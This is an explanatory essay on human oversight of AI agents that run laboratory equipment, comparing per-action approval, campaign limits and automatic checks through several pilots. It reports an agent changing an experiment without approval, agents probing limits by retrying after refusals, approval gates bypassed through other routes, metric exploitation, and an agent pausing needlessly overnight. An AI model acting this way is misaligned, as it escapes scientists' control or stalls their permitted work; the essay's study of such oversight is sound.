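# Human oversight of AI agents that operate laboratory and R&D equipment: approval steps, audit records and what they catch

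## How a language model agent operates laboratory equipment, and where people check it

Human oversight of laboratory agents is how people authorise, limit, stop and later examine the work of AI systems that run scientific equipment. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. Some tools only search the literature or do arithmetic, but laboratories in chemistry, biology, physics and manufacturing now also let agents use tools that dispense liquids, move sample plates, heat furnaces or start measurements. A bad instruction to a furnace or a liquid handler uses up samples, may break the machine, and could hurt somebody.

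*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agents that act outside a chat window, separates an agent's model from the "harness" around it, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the work. The harness is ordinary software that determines which tools the model can use, stores its memory and credentials, and passes on or blocks its requests. A weak model with broad credentials can therefore do more harm than a strong one whose harness permits very little.

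### From a goal to a moving instrument

Researchers who develop drugs and materials often describe their work as a design-make-test-analyze cycle, in which the analysis of one candidate informs the design of the next. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones, so the cycle can continue with nobody at the bench. A series of experiments towards one objective is called a campaign. *AutoLabs*, a paper on automated chemistry, describes the full ambition as automating everything from forming the hypothesis and searching the literature to interpreting the results.

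In a campaign from early 2026, OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes each stage a request went through. People set the goal, to make a test protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which produces protein in an extract of broken-open cells. GPT-5 then planned the experiments. Each plan was a recipe for a plastic plate of 384 small wells, with 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus standards and controls.

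An agent usually turns its plan into tool calls, which are structured requests to a piece of software, such as "inject sample B2". GPT-5's requests were larger, each a file describing a whole plate. Before a file went any further, a program checked it against a schema, a formal description of a permissible plate. The schema fixed the layout, controls, number of copies and permitted volumes, and included a check of each reagent against the inventory. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed.

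The common interface for tool calls is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Under the specification's section on actions, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server publishes each tool's name, description and input format. The application around the model then calls a tool by sending the server its name and inputs.

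At Ginkgo, custom code then turned each plate file into a run on Catalyst, the control software that schedules and commands the instruments. Ginkgo's staff chose to write all the Catalyst protocols themselves rather than have GPT-5 write them, so the model could vary the recipe but not how the robots moved. Other laboratories let the agent write instrument code directly. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer for programmable devices.

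In Ginkgo's laboratory, each instrument sits on its own cart, and robotic arms and a transport track carry plates between the carts. Dispensers filled the wells, and a plate reader took a first measurement to confirm that the wells contained the protein standards and cell extract. Most plates then sat at 30 °C for 20 hours, or up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

The data went back to GPT-5 as a file of protein yields. From the fourth round onwards, the model also received raw fluorescence values, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and the true incubation times. The incubation times matter because results from a plate left ten hours longer may not be directly comparable with the others. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote a laboratory notebook entry and designed the next batch. After six rounds in six months, the best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with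 $698 for the best published method.

### Where a person can step in

An approval gate blocks an action until a person authorises it. It can apply to a single tool call, a plan, or the limits of a whole campaign. The Model Context Protocol recommends human approval but does not require it. Servers "MUST" validate inputs and control access, but there only "SHOULD" be a person who can deny a tool call. Whether a scientist sees a confirmation box therefore depends on the application's developer.

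People gave broad approval early in the GPT-5 campaign by settling the protocols, the schema and the list of reagents. When GPT-5 kept proposing unlisted reagents in its notebook entries, the staff had it rank its suggestions, bought the ones that suppliers sold, and extended the list. To select individual plates, a second language model, prompted to act as a principal investigator, scored the valid designs in the first three rounds. The next two rounds used no scoring, and the last used a rubric that human experts had written for grading GPT-5's reasoning. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the second model's scores picked out better designs, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scoring.

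Review afterwards means that a person examines the readings, the notebook and the logs once a run is over. It happens too late to save that run's samples, but it can help protect later ones. Early in the campaign, GPT-5 reported in its notebook entries that copies of the same mixture gave yields with a spread of more than 40 percent of their average. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and reformulated several of them, and the typical spread fell to 17 percent. Reviewers need a record they can trust, usually called an audit trail: a time-stamped record of who or what did, changed or approved something, kept so that nobody can silently alter it. The agent's notebook entries about its own work are useful evidence, but an audit trail has to come from a system the agent cannot edit.

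Escalation passes a decision to a person when a rule or the agent cannot settle it. At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the robots halt if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. At night, a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). These alerts are triggered by mechanical problems, so they don't catch an experiment that runs smoothly on a wrong assumption. Software can also escalate in the middle of a request, because the Model Context Protocol lets a server respond to a tool call by requesting more information and wait for the answer before completing the call.

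An emergency stop halts the equipment at once, through a physical button or a software command. It works only if a person or sensor detects the problem in time. Zhu and Cai warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". In a laboratory left empty overnight, for example, nobody is there to press the button.

Two further protections work without a person. An automatic check is a fixed software rule, such as Ginkgo's schema, that allows or refuses an agent's request without the agent's cooperation. An interlock is built into the equipment and responds to the machine's condition, preventing a dangerous state whatever command arrives. For example, a centrifuge will not spin with its lid open. After an automatic check refuses a request, the agent can often try again. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications return errors such as "value out of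 range" to the model so that it can correct the request and retry. This helps when the agent has made a simple mistake, but it also lets an agent find the limits by trial and error.

### Four kinds of error

What these safeguards have to catch falls into four kinds, and a safeguard that is good at one can be useless against another.

The most obvious risk is damage to equipment. If an agent gives a liquid handler the wrong height for a plate, the machine can drive its pipette tips into the plastic. Control software will reject a command that does not exist, but it will send a valid command with a wrong number to the motor unless something checks the number.

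Danger to people or the public includes both toxic gas in the room and harm far outside it. In NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warns that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. He and colleagues have written about the possible use of AI to mass-produce viruses. Such harm could occur even if the agent and the robots did exactly what the user requested.

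An experiment can also run properly but be scientifically invalid. This happened twice in the GPT-5 campaign. In one plate design, the model overrode the fixed volume of a base buffer to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the reactions over their 20-microlitre limit. In a later one, its code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well ended up with only glucose and ribose, which make no protein on their own, so the plate produced none. Both designs had passed the schema, and the robots executed them. Smith and colleagues found the faults after the runs and added a rule to the schema to prevent the buffer error from recurring. They put the rate of flawed designs at under 1 percent, two plates out of 480. That count includes only the errors people noticed, and a subtler mistake in a plate that still made some protein would have looked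 like an ordinary poor recipe.

The remaining kind is a false reading or report of a result, in which the instrument gives a wrong value or somebody (the agent included) makes a claim that the data do not support. The A-Lab's best-known paper, published in *Nature* in 2023, reported that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the measurements supported the claims, and a correction followed, as Sisson recounts. No gate on the robots' actions would have helped, because the dispute was about what the finished powders were.

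### From the 2023 demonstrations to current practice

Agents of this type reached the laboratory in 2023, with two systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, presented Coscientist, in which a planning model could search the web, run Python code, read equipment documentation and carry out experiments. It planned two well-known types of carbon-coupling reaction and wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot. The first version of the code used the wrong name for a heater-shaker function, so Coscientist checked the documentation and corrected it. The corrected code ran, and analysis showed the expected products. People carried the plates between machines but made none of the decisions. In a separate run at a remote commercial laboratory, the instrument injected an air bubble along with a caffeine sample,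 which Boiko and colleagues took as a sign that such laboratories need automated quality control.

ChemCrow, its contemporary, gave GPT-4 a set of 18 chemistry tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), it planned and ran the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts on RoboRXN, IBM's robotic chemistry platform. The model wrote out its reasoning, named a tool and its input, and paused while a program ran the tool and returned the result. When the platform's own validation found a fault such as too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until it passed, which would typically have required a chemist. Its safety rules stopped execution if a reaction looked dangerous or the target was a controlled chemical. These early systems therefore already had automatic checks, retries after a refusal and stops on a risk signal,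 but they ran only a few reactions, which their makers could watch one by one.

By 2026 the scale is different: the six rounds of the GPT-5 campaign covered 29,527 distinct mixtures, far more than anyone would confirm individually. Ginkgo Bioworks announced that it would move all of its research services onto its autonomous laboratory in Boston, decommission its traditional benches, and accept protocols from outside scientists. The drug company Novo is buying a Ginkgo system for its research site in Massachusetts, according to Chowdhry's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*, and Ginkgo's technology can connect with agents that write experimental protocols. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October 2026, describes agents that are linked to laboratory robots and design proteins to bind to cancer targets, with each round of measurements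 feeding the next design.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists as a limitation that protocol improvements and reagent handling still required human oversight, and Ginkgo's founders told NPR that people are still needed to provide the right questions and constraints. But the work people do in these laboratories has shifted from individual steps to setting up the campaign, repairing it and judging the results.

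### Four views on where oversight should sit

People disagree about whether that move is a good one. The most cautious view is that a person should approve each consequential action before it happens, because a spent sample, a wrecked instrument or a toxic release can't be undone. Others would have people approve the limits of a campaign (its methods, samples, quantities and number of runs) and let the agent act freely within them, because a scientist who has to confirm hundreds of routine steps will stop reading them. People with a more engineering-minded view would rely mainly on automatic checks and interlocks, which work at any hour and don't depend on human attention or the agent's good behaviour. Still others think complete records matter most, with a named person responsible for each decision, because errors will get past any check and someone has to be able to find them afterwards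 and answer for them.

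## The case for a person approving each consequential action

People who want a person to approve each consequential action argue that laboratory mistakes can be harder to undo than software mistakes. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file that a coding agent wrongly deleted, but a biologist can't recover the last of a tissue sample after an agent pipettes it into the wrong buffer. A bad action may also damage the instrument or harm somebody's health, so they think it is worth waiting, perhaps a few hours, for a person to review the request before the agent acts.

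By a rough calculation, the case for having a person approve each action is strong when a fault could cause a very large loss and poor for routine pipetting. Reviewing one action is worth about p × c × L, where p is the chance that the action is faulty, c is the catch rate (the share of faulty actions that the reviewer notices) and L is the loss the fault would cause. The review is worthwhile if this exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. If one action in 10,000 would wreck equipment worth $700,000, and the reviewer notices half of such faults, each review saves $35 on average. If the worst outcome is instead a wasted test worth $100, and one action in 240 is faulty (the rate of flawed plates that people noticed in the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo), the same reviewer saves about 21 cents per review.

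In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) warn that an unattended laboratory could make a virus more harmful or produce a controlled drug. They call both scenarios unlikely, but a more harmful virus could cause losses too large to price, so even a tiny probability of creating one would justify the time a person spends approving each consequential action.

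Requiring approval also means that someone knew about each consequential action and can explain why it was allowed. This matters because scientists who delegate a research task to AI remain responsible for how it is done, according to *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which the AI research institute Ai2 published in November 2026. Without approval, responsibility falls on whoever started the agent, who may never have heard of the step that went wrong.

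### What Genentech's agent got wrong about bubbles

The case for approval also rests on the agents' weakness in physical reasoning. Language models learn about the physical world through text and images. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, wrote that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight, and gave an example from the drug company Genentech. The statement was part of its announcement of the Model Hardware Standard, the driver layer through which several laboratories had let Claude run their equipment.

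Researchers at Genentech had Claude automate the BCA assay, a standard measurement of how much protein a sample contains, using a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader together. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an article that summarises the partners' accounts, Claude had to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a solution of the protein albumin. It arrived at about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the thicker albumin solution, and Genentech's automation experts confirmed that both values were reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

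Claude had more trouble with bubbles, which change the volume the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that find the liquid's surface, and spoil the optical reading at the end. Claude treated the resulting error as a software fault and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the cause was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and it went into a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

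This is good evidence that an agent can handle the numbers competently without understanding how the liquid behaves. It is weaker evidence that a person should approve each action. The researchers stepped in after Claude had already made more foam, and an approval step might not have stopped the first retry, because the request would have looked like an ordinary second attempt with a new speed setting. To refuse it, a reviewer would have had to look at the well, or at least see the error and suspect bubbles.

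Better sensors could remove part of the problem. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a 2026 blog essay about the pilots, describes an example from Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner in the preview. A camera detected bubbles in a reagent tube, and the software messaged a human operator, who carried the liquid to a centrifuge and back. Models are also improving quickly, so the argument that they lack physical intuition may not last. The argument that some losses are irreversible would still apply to a better model, though fewer actions would be worth reviewing if the model were less likely to make mistakes.

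### How an action-by-action gate works

The software around the model holds each tool call until a person approves it. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the instrument. Anthropic lists the Model Context Protocol, a command line and code files as three ways for an agent to control equipment through its standard. If a laboratory requires confirmation for only one of them and leaves the other two open, the agent can still operate the instrument without approval.

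The request has to show the reviewer at least the tool and its inputs, for example "draw 50 microlitres from well C4 at 10 microlitres per second". With these, the reviewer can spot a volume ten times too large but can't judge whether to draw from C4 at all. That judgment also requires the latest readings and errors, the amount of sample left, the agent's reason for the step and preferably a camera image. Helleckes and colleagues recommend dashboards with live process data, the model's uncertainty, and alerts when conditions differ from those the model has learned from. The agent's stated reason deserves some suspicion, since at Genentech it would presumably have described a software fault.

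A single request can also cover many actions. Anthropic describes Claude working out how to align a laser by repeatedly adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera. Claude then wrote a script that does the whole alignment with one command. Anyone who approves that command approves every movement in it, so the reviewer has to read or test the code first. This takes longer than reading a tool call, and even a good bench scientist may not be able to do it.

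The choice of approver should depend on what could go wrong. The scientist who designed an experiment can judge whether it is worth using up a sample, but may not know whether a new setting will damage a laser. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends that an institution be able to name, before a run starts, who approves the procedure, who reviews departures from it and who can interrupt it. Its tests for an approver are whether they can see the relevant evidence, have enough time to weigh it, know the alternatives and are free to refuse. A junior technician may not be free to refuse if they would have to justify the idle robots to the head of the laboratory.

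Some approval steps let the reviewer edit a request as well as approve or refuse it, which saves time when only a volume is wrong. But an edited request is a new action, so it should go through the automatic checks again. The agent also has to receive the changed value, or it will analyse the result as if the machine had dispensed the original amount. Before acting on any approval, the software should confirm that conditions still match the request, because liquid in an open plate may partly evaporate between a request at 2 a.m. and an approval at 9 a.m.

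Somebody has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an approval request. The software can keep waiting, treat silence as a refusal, try another person, or put the equipment into a safe state. Treating silence as consent would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. Waiting does no harm to an idle robot, but it can ruin living cells or leave a plate like Ginkgo's incubating too long.

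A pilot at the University of Washington used an approval step for one well-chosen decision. Zihao Song, a doctoral student in the Baker and Pinglay laboratories, had an agent supervise qPCR, a method that copies a stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling while the instrument plots the amount. The agent monitors the curve and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and sets the instrument to hold at 4 °C. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives these details; in its short summary, Anthropic writes only that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, omitting the researcher's role in the decision.

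This suits a human approver well. The agent has done the tedious watching, and the researcher has only one decision to make, about a curve they know how to read. But if the reaction keeps cycling while the researcher is at lunch, the answer may come too late. A researcher can usually run a few more cycles later but can't undo any, so the cold hold would be the sensible default if the researcher doesn't reply.

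### Which actions count as consequential

Before a person can approve each consequential action, someone has to decide which actions are consequential. There are several ways to do this, and the retry at Genentech is a useful test of them.

The simplest rule goes by the type of command. An agent may read values freely but needs approval for write commands, which change a setting or start a movement. This rule would have sent the retry to a reviewer, along with almost every other step of the assay. It would also let some harmful actions through. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a command labelled "read" may start a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen, and recommends classifying commands by their physical effect instead.

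That is a better guide, but it takes more work. Staff would have to go through each instrument's commands and mark those that can use up a scarce sample, release something dangerous or do permanent damage. They probably wouldn't have marked a second draw from the same well. The marking also has to depend on the situation, because the same dispensing command is trivial with water and serious with the last of a sample.

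Helleckes and colleagues recommend a mandatory human checkpoint whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range, and clear tiers for when a system may only suggest an action and when it may act. If the laboratory counted an instrument error as an out-of-range measurement, the checkpoint would have brought in a person to deal with the bubbles before the first retry. Every other rule either does worse on this case or also stops nearly everything else. But the checkpoint can only catch faults that produce an odd reading, and it would also have stopped the run for the missed pipette tips, which Claude fixed by itself. Helleckes and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how often AI tools for designing and troubleshooting experiments fail, and what human oversight they need in production.

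A laboratory can also let the agent decide when to ask for approval. This is easy to set up and adapts to the situation, but an agent has no reason to stop for a physical hazard it doesn't understand. The approach would have failed at Genentech, where Claude went straight to another attempt.

Some decisions are hard to classify under any rule. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent found that a dose-response curve fitted the data too poorly. It discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a fresh one, lowering the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre. The second curve fitted well, but nobody had approved the change. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes between permission to judge a measurement, to use another plate and to alter the experiment. Little was at stake because the plates held a coloured dye instead of a drug, and the essay accepts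 that an expert would probably have made the same decision. If the wells had held a scarce drug candidate, a cautious laboratory would have wanted a person to decide on the new plate and the new concentration.

### Caught by a specialist, paused overnight

Both sides of the debate can cite the pilot at QuEra. The company builds quantum computers from individual atoms, which it controls with lasers that must hold an extremely precise frequency. When a laser loses its frequency lock, an expert needs five to ten minutes to restore it, and has sometimes had to drive in at night. QuEra gave Claude a test system with about $700,000 of hardware and had it develop a program that restores the lock.

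After a disturbance, a laser may settle at a wrong frequency and stay there, and an observer can easily think it is locked correctly. The program therefore has to compare the wavelength with an absolute reference before it reports success. In *Holding the Light* (2026), QuEra credits its laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, with catching the agent more than once before it spent effort on things that "looked right and were not". No other pilot gives better support for having an expert watch closely, but QuEra doesn't describe the incidents or say how many there were, so readers can't calculate a catch rate. The finished program restored the right frequency in 695 of 700 trials, and in the other five it correctly did not report success.

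QuEra also writes that people reviewed every step, but they can't have approved each action in advance. noze describes hundreds of unattended passes overnight, in which separate instances of Claude proposed a change, wrote it into the script, ran it on the laser and read the log. When the agent later tuned the lock to reduce noise, it evaluated roughly 12,500 settings. At 30 seconds each, approving them would have taken about 104 hours. A defender of approval gates could fairly reply that these settings weren't consequential, because the system detected and reversed any that made the laser drop its lock. Even so, Ostroumov seems to have been supervising the direction of the work rather than approving commands.

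According to noze, Claude often stopped on its own initiative to ask for human confirmation before actions it rated even slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused all night because nobody was there to reply. Such delays are the main practical objection to approving each action, since laboratories automate partly so that work can continue while people sleep. One tuning run at QuEra completed 363 experiments in 16 hours, so an eight-hour pause at that rate would mean about 180 fewer experiments. Frequent requests may also lead reviewers to approve actions automatically.

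QuEra's team accepted the delay, commenting that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". This is easy to agree with for a laser, because the experiment can resume in the morning and only time is lost. In a laboratory with perishable samples, some could spoil whenever a request went unanswered, and the choice between caution and progress would be harder. Somebody could stay on call to answer, but at QuEra that would bring back the night-time interruptions that the project was supposed to end.

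### What scientists want to keep under human control

Ai2 asked 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences where they would welcome agents, what could go wrong and which safeguards they would need. Many liked the idea of handing over large datasets, coding, documenting procedures and administrative work, and as a group they didn't ask to approve every step. They were more protective of their ability to check the results. Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications, and they worried about confident responses with subtle errors.

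Ai2 groups what the interviewees need to trust an agent under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. An approval gate helps with accountability but much less with validation, because a person approving an injection does not yet know whether the measurement will be right. Ai2 also concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how they operate, which would give scientists a say in the design of the work more than in each action.

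Ai2 interviewed only seventeen people, too few to represent scientists in general. It found them through a network of researchers from its earlier survey work, so they may be more interested in AI than their colleagues are. Most of the examples Ai2 reports concern reading, coding and data analysis, and few involve equipment. What people say they want in an interview may also differ from what they do after dozens of requests in a day.

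Some interviewees worried about their own expertise. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing.

da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) raise the same worry in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, an opinion article in *Digital Discovery*. They argue that people need to do more than remain present, and that the harder problem is how to keep them "meaningfully engaged". They draw on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to monitor for rare and serious failures while taking away the routine practice that would have taught them how to respond. Somebody who trained in an automated laboratory may know only the error code, and not how a pipette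 feels when something is wrong, which a scientist learns from years of pipetting by hand.

A reviewer with the right job title can read and approve a request without being able to tell a good retry from a bad one. Genentech's researchers could correct Claude because they knew how a protein solution behaves when a machine stirs it.

da Silva and colleagues offer little direct evidence that automated laboratories are already eroding such skills. They report no new data. Their main case is the disputed A-Lab paper, in which outside chemists found the errors after publication, and this says little about whether the laboratory's own staff had lost any ability. One of their contrasting success stories even seems to be the same A-Lab work, since the citation has the same lead authors and the title that the *Nature* paper carried before its correction. Another, a mobile robotic chemist from 2020,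 is more persuasive, but there the researchers set the boundaries, interpreted the trends and changed the direction of the work. They didn't approve each experiment.

The QuEra pilot is a better example of the problem, although the company presents the pilot as good news. Ostroumov presumably recognised the agent's plausible mistakes from long experience with lasers. QuEra writes that this kind of know-how has passed from student to student for more than twenty years and can now be built into a controller. If the controller works as well as the trials suggest, fewer people will learn to recover a laser by hand, and a later agent's requests may go to reviewers who have never done it.

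## The case for approving the limits of a campaign instead of each step

When a scientist has to approve every action, most of their answers follow from decisions they made when designing the experiment: what to look for, which samples to use and how much of each to use up. People who favour campaign limits want the scientist to approve those decisions once, before the campaign starts, and to hear from the agent after that only about exceptions.

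One argument for approving limits is that it makes better use of the scientist's attention. Setting an objective and a budget takes knowledge of the chemistry and of what the laboratory can afford, and the scientist can do it in the daytime with the whole experiment in view. Confirming the fourteenth injection takes very little of that knowledge. Limits also protect scarce samples. A reviewer who sees requests one at a time can use up a sample because each additional injection looks harmless. A cap of 20 injections prevents this, and because the cap is a number, software can check every request against it at any hour.

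Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland make a more practical case in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*. They call early or excessive stops a common failure when agents work in a loop. They recommend that the scientist and the agent agree on goals and boundaries beforehand, so that the scientist can make the corrections in one sitting and the agent can then run for a long time. They would still have software flag irreversible actions for a person's sign-off. Their advice draws on six projects in their research group, including one in which an agent set up an uncalibrated magnetic resonance spectrometer. They haven't yet measured how much their approach improves results.

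### What the limits contain

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2026) gives the most detailed example. Its agent chooses which samples to measure by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, a technique that separates a mixture and measures the masses of its molecules. One approval covers the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the allowed wells, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections.

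The objective in their experiment was to find the well with the most product, and the metric is the number the agent uses to score each well. Reed and colleagues recommend freezing key metrics because language models sometimes exploit a target instead of doing the work it is meant to measure. A badly chosen metric can also mislead an agent that isn't exploiting it. Some of the Toronto mixtures used up nearly all of the starting material but made little product, so an agent that scored wells by how much starting material was used up would have picked poor ones.

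The method, which is the full set of instrument settings, stays locked because signals from different wells are comparable only if every sample goes through the same procedure. The list of wells, the volume and the number of injections limit what the agent can use. A laboratory may also want to limit the agent's access to data. Ai2 concludes from its interviews that even a correct result may be unusable if the agent opened confidential files without the researcher's authorisation. In Toronto, the agent could access only the projects its user belonged to.

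Only people can widen these limits or approve a campaign, and the agent can't run one until a person has also turned on a separate "Agent execution" switch in the project's chat room. The person can turn the switch off at any time, cancel the agent's current turn, or press an emergency stop that blocks further submissions until somebody releases it. None of these controls interrupts an injection that is already running. The agent can't delete records or alter the history of its tool calls.

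### The oxidant screen in Toronto

Liu and colleagues tried this arrangement on a known reaction that joins two molecules of p-toluidine into an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes. The reaction needs an oxidant, and a poor choice gives other products or destroys the starting material. The agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed the design. People prepared the 28 wells by hand, left them to react for 16 hours, filtered the contents and loaded the plate into the instrument. The agent then decided which wells to inject, in what order, and whether to repeat any. Each injection normally used 0.2 microlitres, so delegating these decisions was fairly low-risk.

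The agent drafted the campaign limits from the researcher's description. An approval card in the chat then displayed the wells, the objective, the budget and the method, and the researcher could approve or deny the whole set. Having the agent draft the limits saves the researcher time, but the researcher must then notice anything the agent misunderstood or left out.

After approval, each request to inject a well passed through several checks:

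1. On the laboratory server, the software around the model checked the request's inputs, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the method.
2. The laboratory's record system confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project, and opened a measurement record.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked its state, its queue and a separate list of approved methods.
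4. The software asked the instrument for its status, to find out whether the run had failed to launch.

The model had no other route to the instrument, and each refusal returned an error with the reason. When a measurement finished, a background program copied the data into the project and woke the agent, which analysed the result and chose what to do next.

The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength worked best, giving about 30 percent of the theoretical yield. The best well with any other oxidant gave about 8 percent as much signal. The agent flagged the two unusable wells as probable failed transfers. Three organic chemists found the agent's identification of the product consistent with the data, and the team confirmed it by synthesising a reference sample.

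The researcher's longest gap between messages was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each injection had needed approval, someone would have had to answer a request every 39 minutes on average, or the instrument would have stood idle.

### What the checks refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room. The checks refused or deferred 12 of them:

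| Reason | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not enabled agent execution | 1 |
| The instrument's 20-run queue was full | 1 |

Only one of the 12 refusals concerned missing human authorisation. The agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had turned on the execution switch, and after the refusal it posted the request in the chat room. The other 11 usefully prevented duplicates and collisions, routine problems that a person reading an approval card would have had little chance of spotting. A thirteenth refusal came after the team had exported the log, when the agent resubmitted a failed well while somebody was operating the instrument directly.

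The checks refused 10 of the agent's well submissions and allowed 31, so they blocked roughly a quarter of its attempts to use the instrument. Across all 465 calls, they refused 12, or under 3 percent, but most of those calls had nothing to do with starting the instrument.

None of the refusals involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an overspent budget, so the campaign never tested whether the limits would hold. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes, so the checks had nothing to stop for at least the last seven and a half hours of the long gap. The agent's behavior on this task is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about an agent that keeps trying to exceed its limits while nobody is watching.

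The budget also had a gap, because it covered only 20 of the 32 injections. Before the researcher approved the campaign, the agent had already injected 11 wells through a separate route for single measurements, which required the execution switch but no campaign approval. Neither those runs nor a solvent blank counted towards the limit. Nobody was trying to evade it, and there was enough sample, but a laboratory with a scarce sample would need one budget that covers every route. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, based on their work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. They write that a script, a notebook or a second agent must not get around an approval's conditions by taking another path to the same equipment.

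### The limit that changed after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record. From then on, the software checked each request against a limit that had never appeared on an approval card.

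The change did no harm. The researcher was entitled to set the limit, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But I think this event matters more than the 12 refusals, because every check on the budget depended on one stored number, which a person could change without passing any of those checks. A typing error could have entered the record the same way. Liu and colleagues designed the system so that the agent couldn't change its own limits, and they acknowledge that changes made outside the approval step remain a weakness.

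Amendments like this are likely to be common, because research rarely goes to plan. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent that designed AI models under a human-written brief, and lists every human intervention. People amended the brief when progress stalled, and again to demand bolder hypotheses, adding five example directions. The agent later tried adaptations of all five. An amendment can shape the results as much as the original approval does, so it deserves the same care.

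Du and colleagues propose tying each approval to a specific target, a proposed change and the conditions under which the approval remains valid. The software would check these again just before execution, and a remembered approval must not authorise a later action. In Toronto, such a rule could have paused the campaign until the researcher approved a new card with the higher limit, which would probably have taken a minute.

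The injection limit also affected how the agent searched. Because the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent chose wells sensibly. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns, in which the agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and received stored data for each well it selected. With a limit of one or two injections, it never found the best well. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

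In the only run with a budget of 28, however, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and didn't reach the best well until the 21st injection. At the simulated 15 minutes per injection, that is about three and a half hours later than usual. One run can't establish a pattern, and random selection is a weak baseline. Still, a researcher who sets a generous limit as a precaution may slow the search without realising it.

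Nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's turn during the physical campaign. The team also didn't test a campaign in which a predefined bad condition pauses the work and calls a person to decide whether to resume. This is a serious gap, because a scientist who isn't overseeing the routine steps has to be brought in when something goes wrong. The Toronto campaign is good evidence that an agent can do routine measurements within approved limits, but it provides almost no evidence about how well exceptions reach a person. Its checks also don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

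### Approving a whole plan before it runs

A person can also approve the exact steps in advance, which leaves the agent less freedom than campaign limits do. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built this into Osprey, a software framework for agents that help operate particle accelerators. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, argue that an agent that decides one step at a time can lose track of its goal and carry early errors into later steps. They add that this approach gives people few natural points to intervene before a costly action. Their system wrote a complete plan before calling any tool. An operator could approve, edit or reject individual steps and turn plan review on or off with a typed command.

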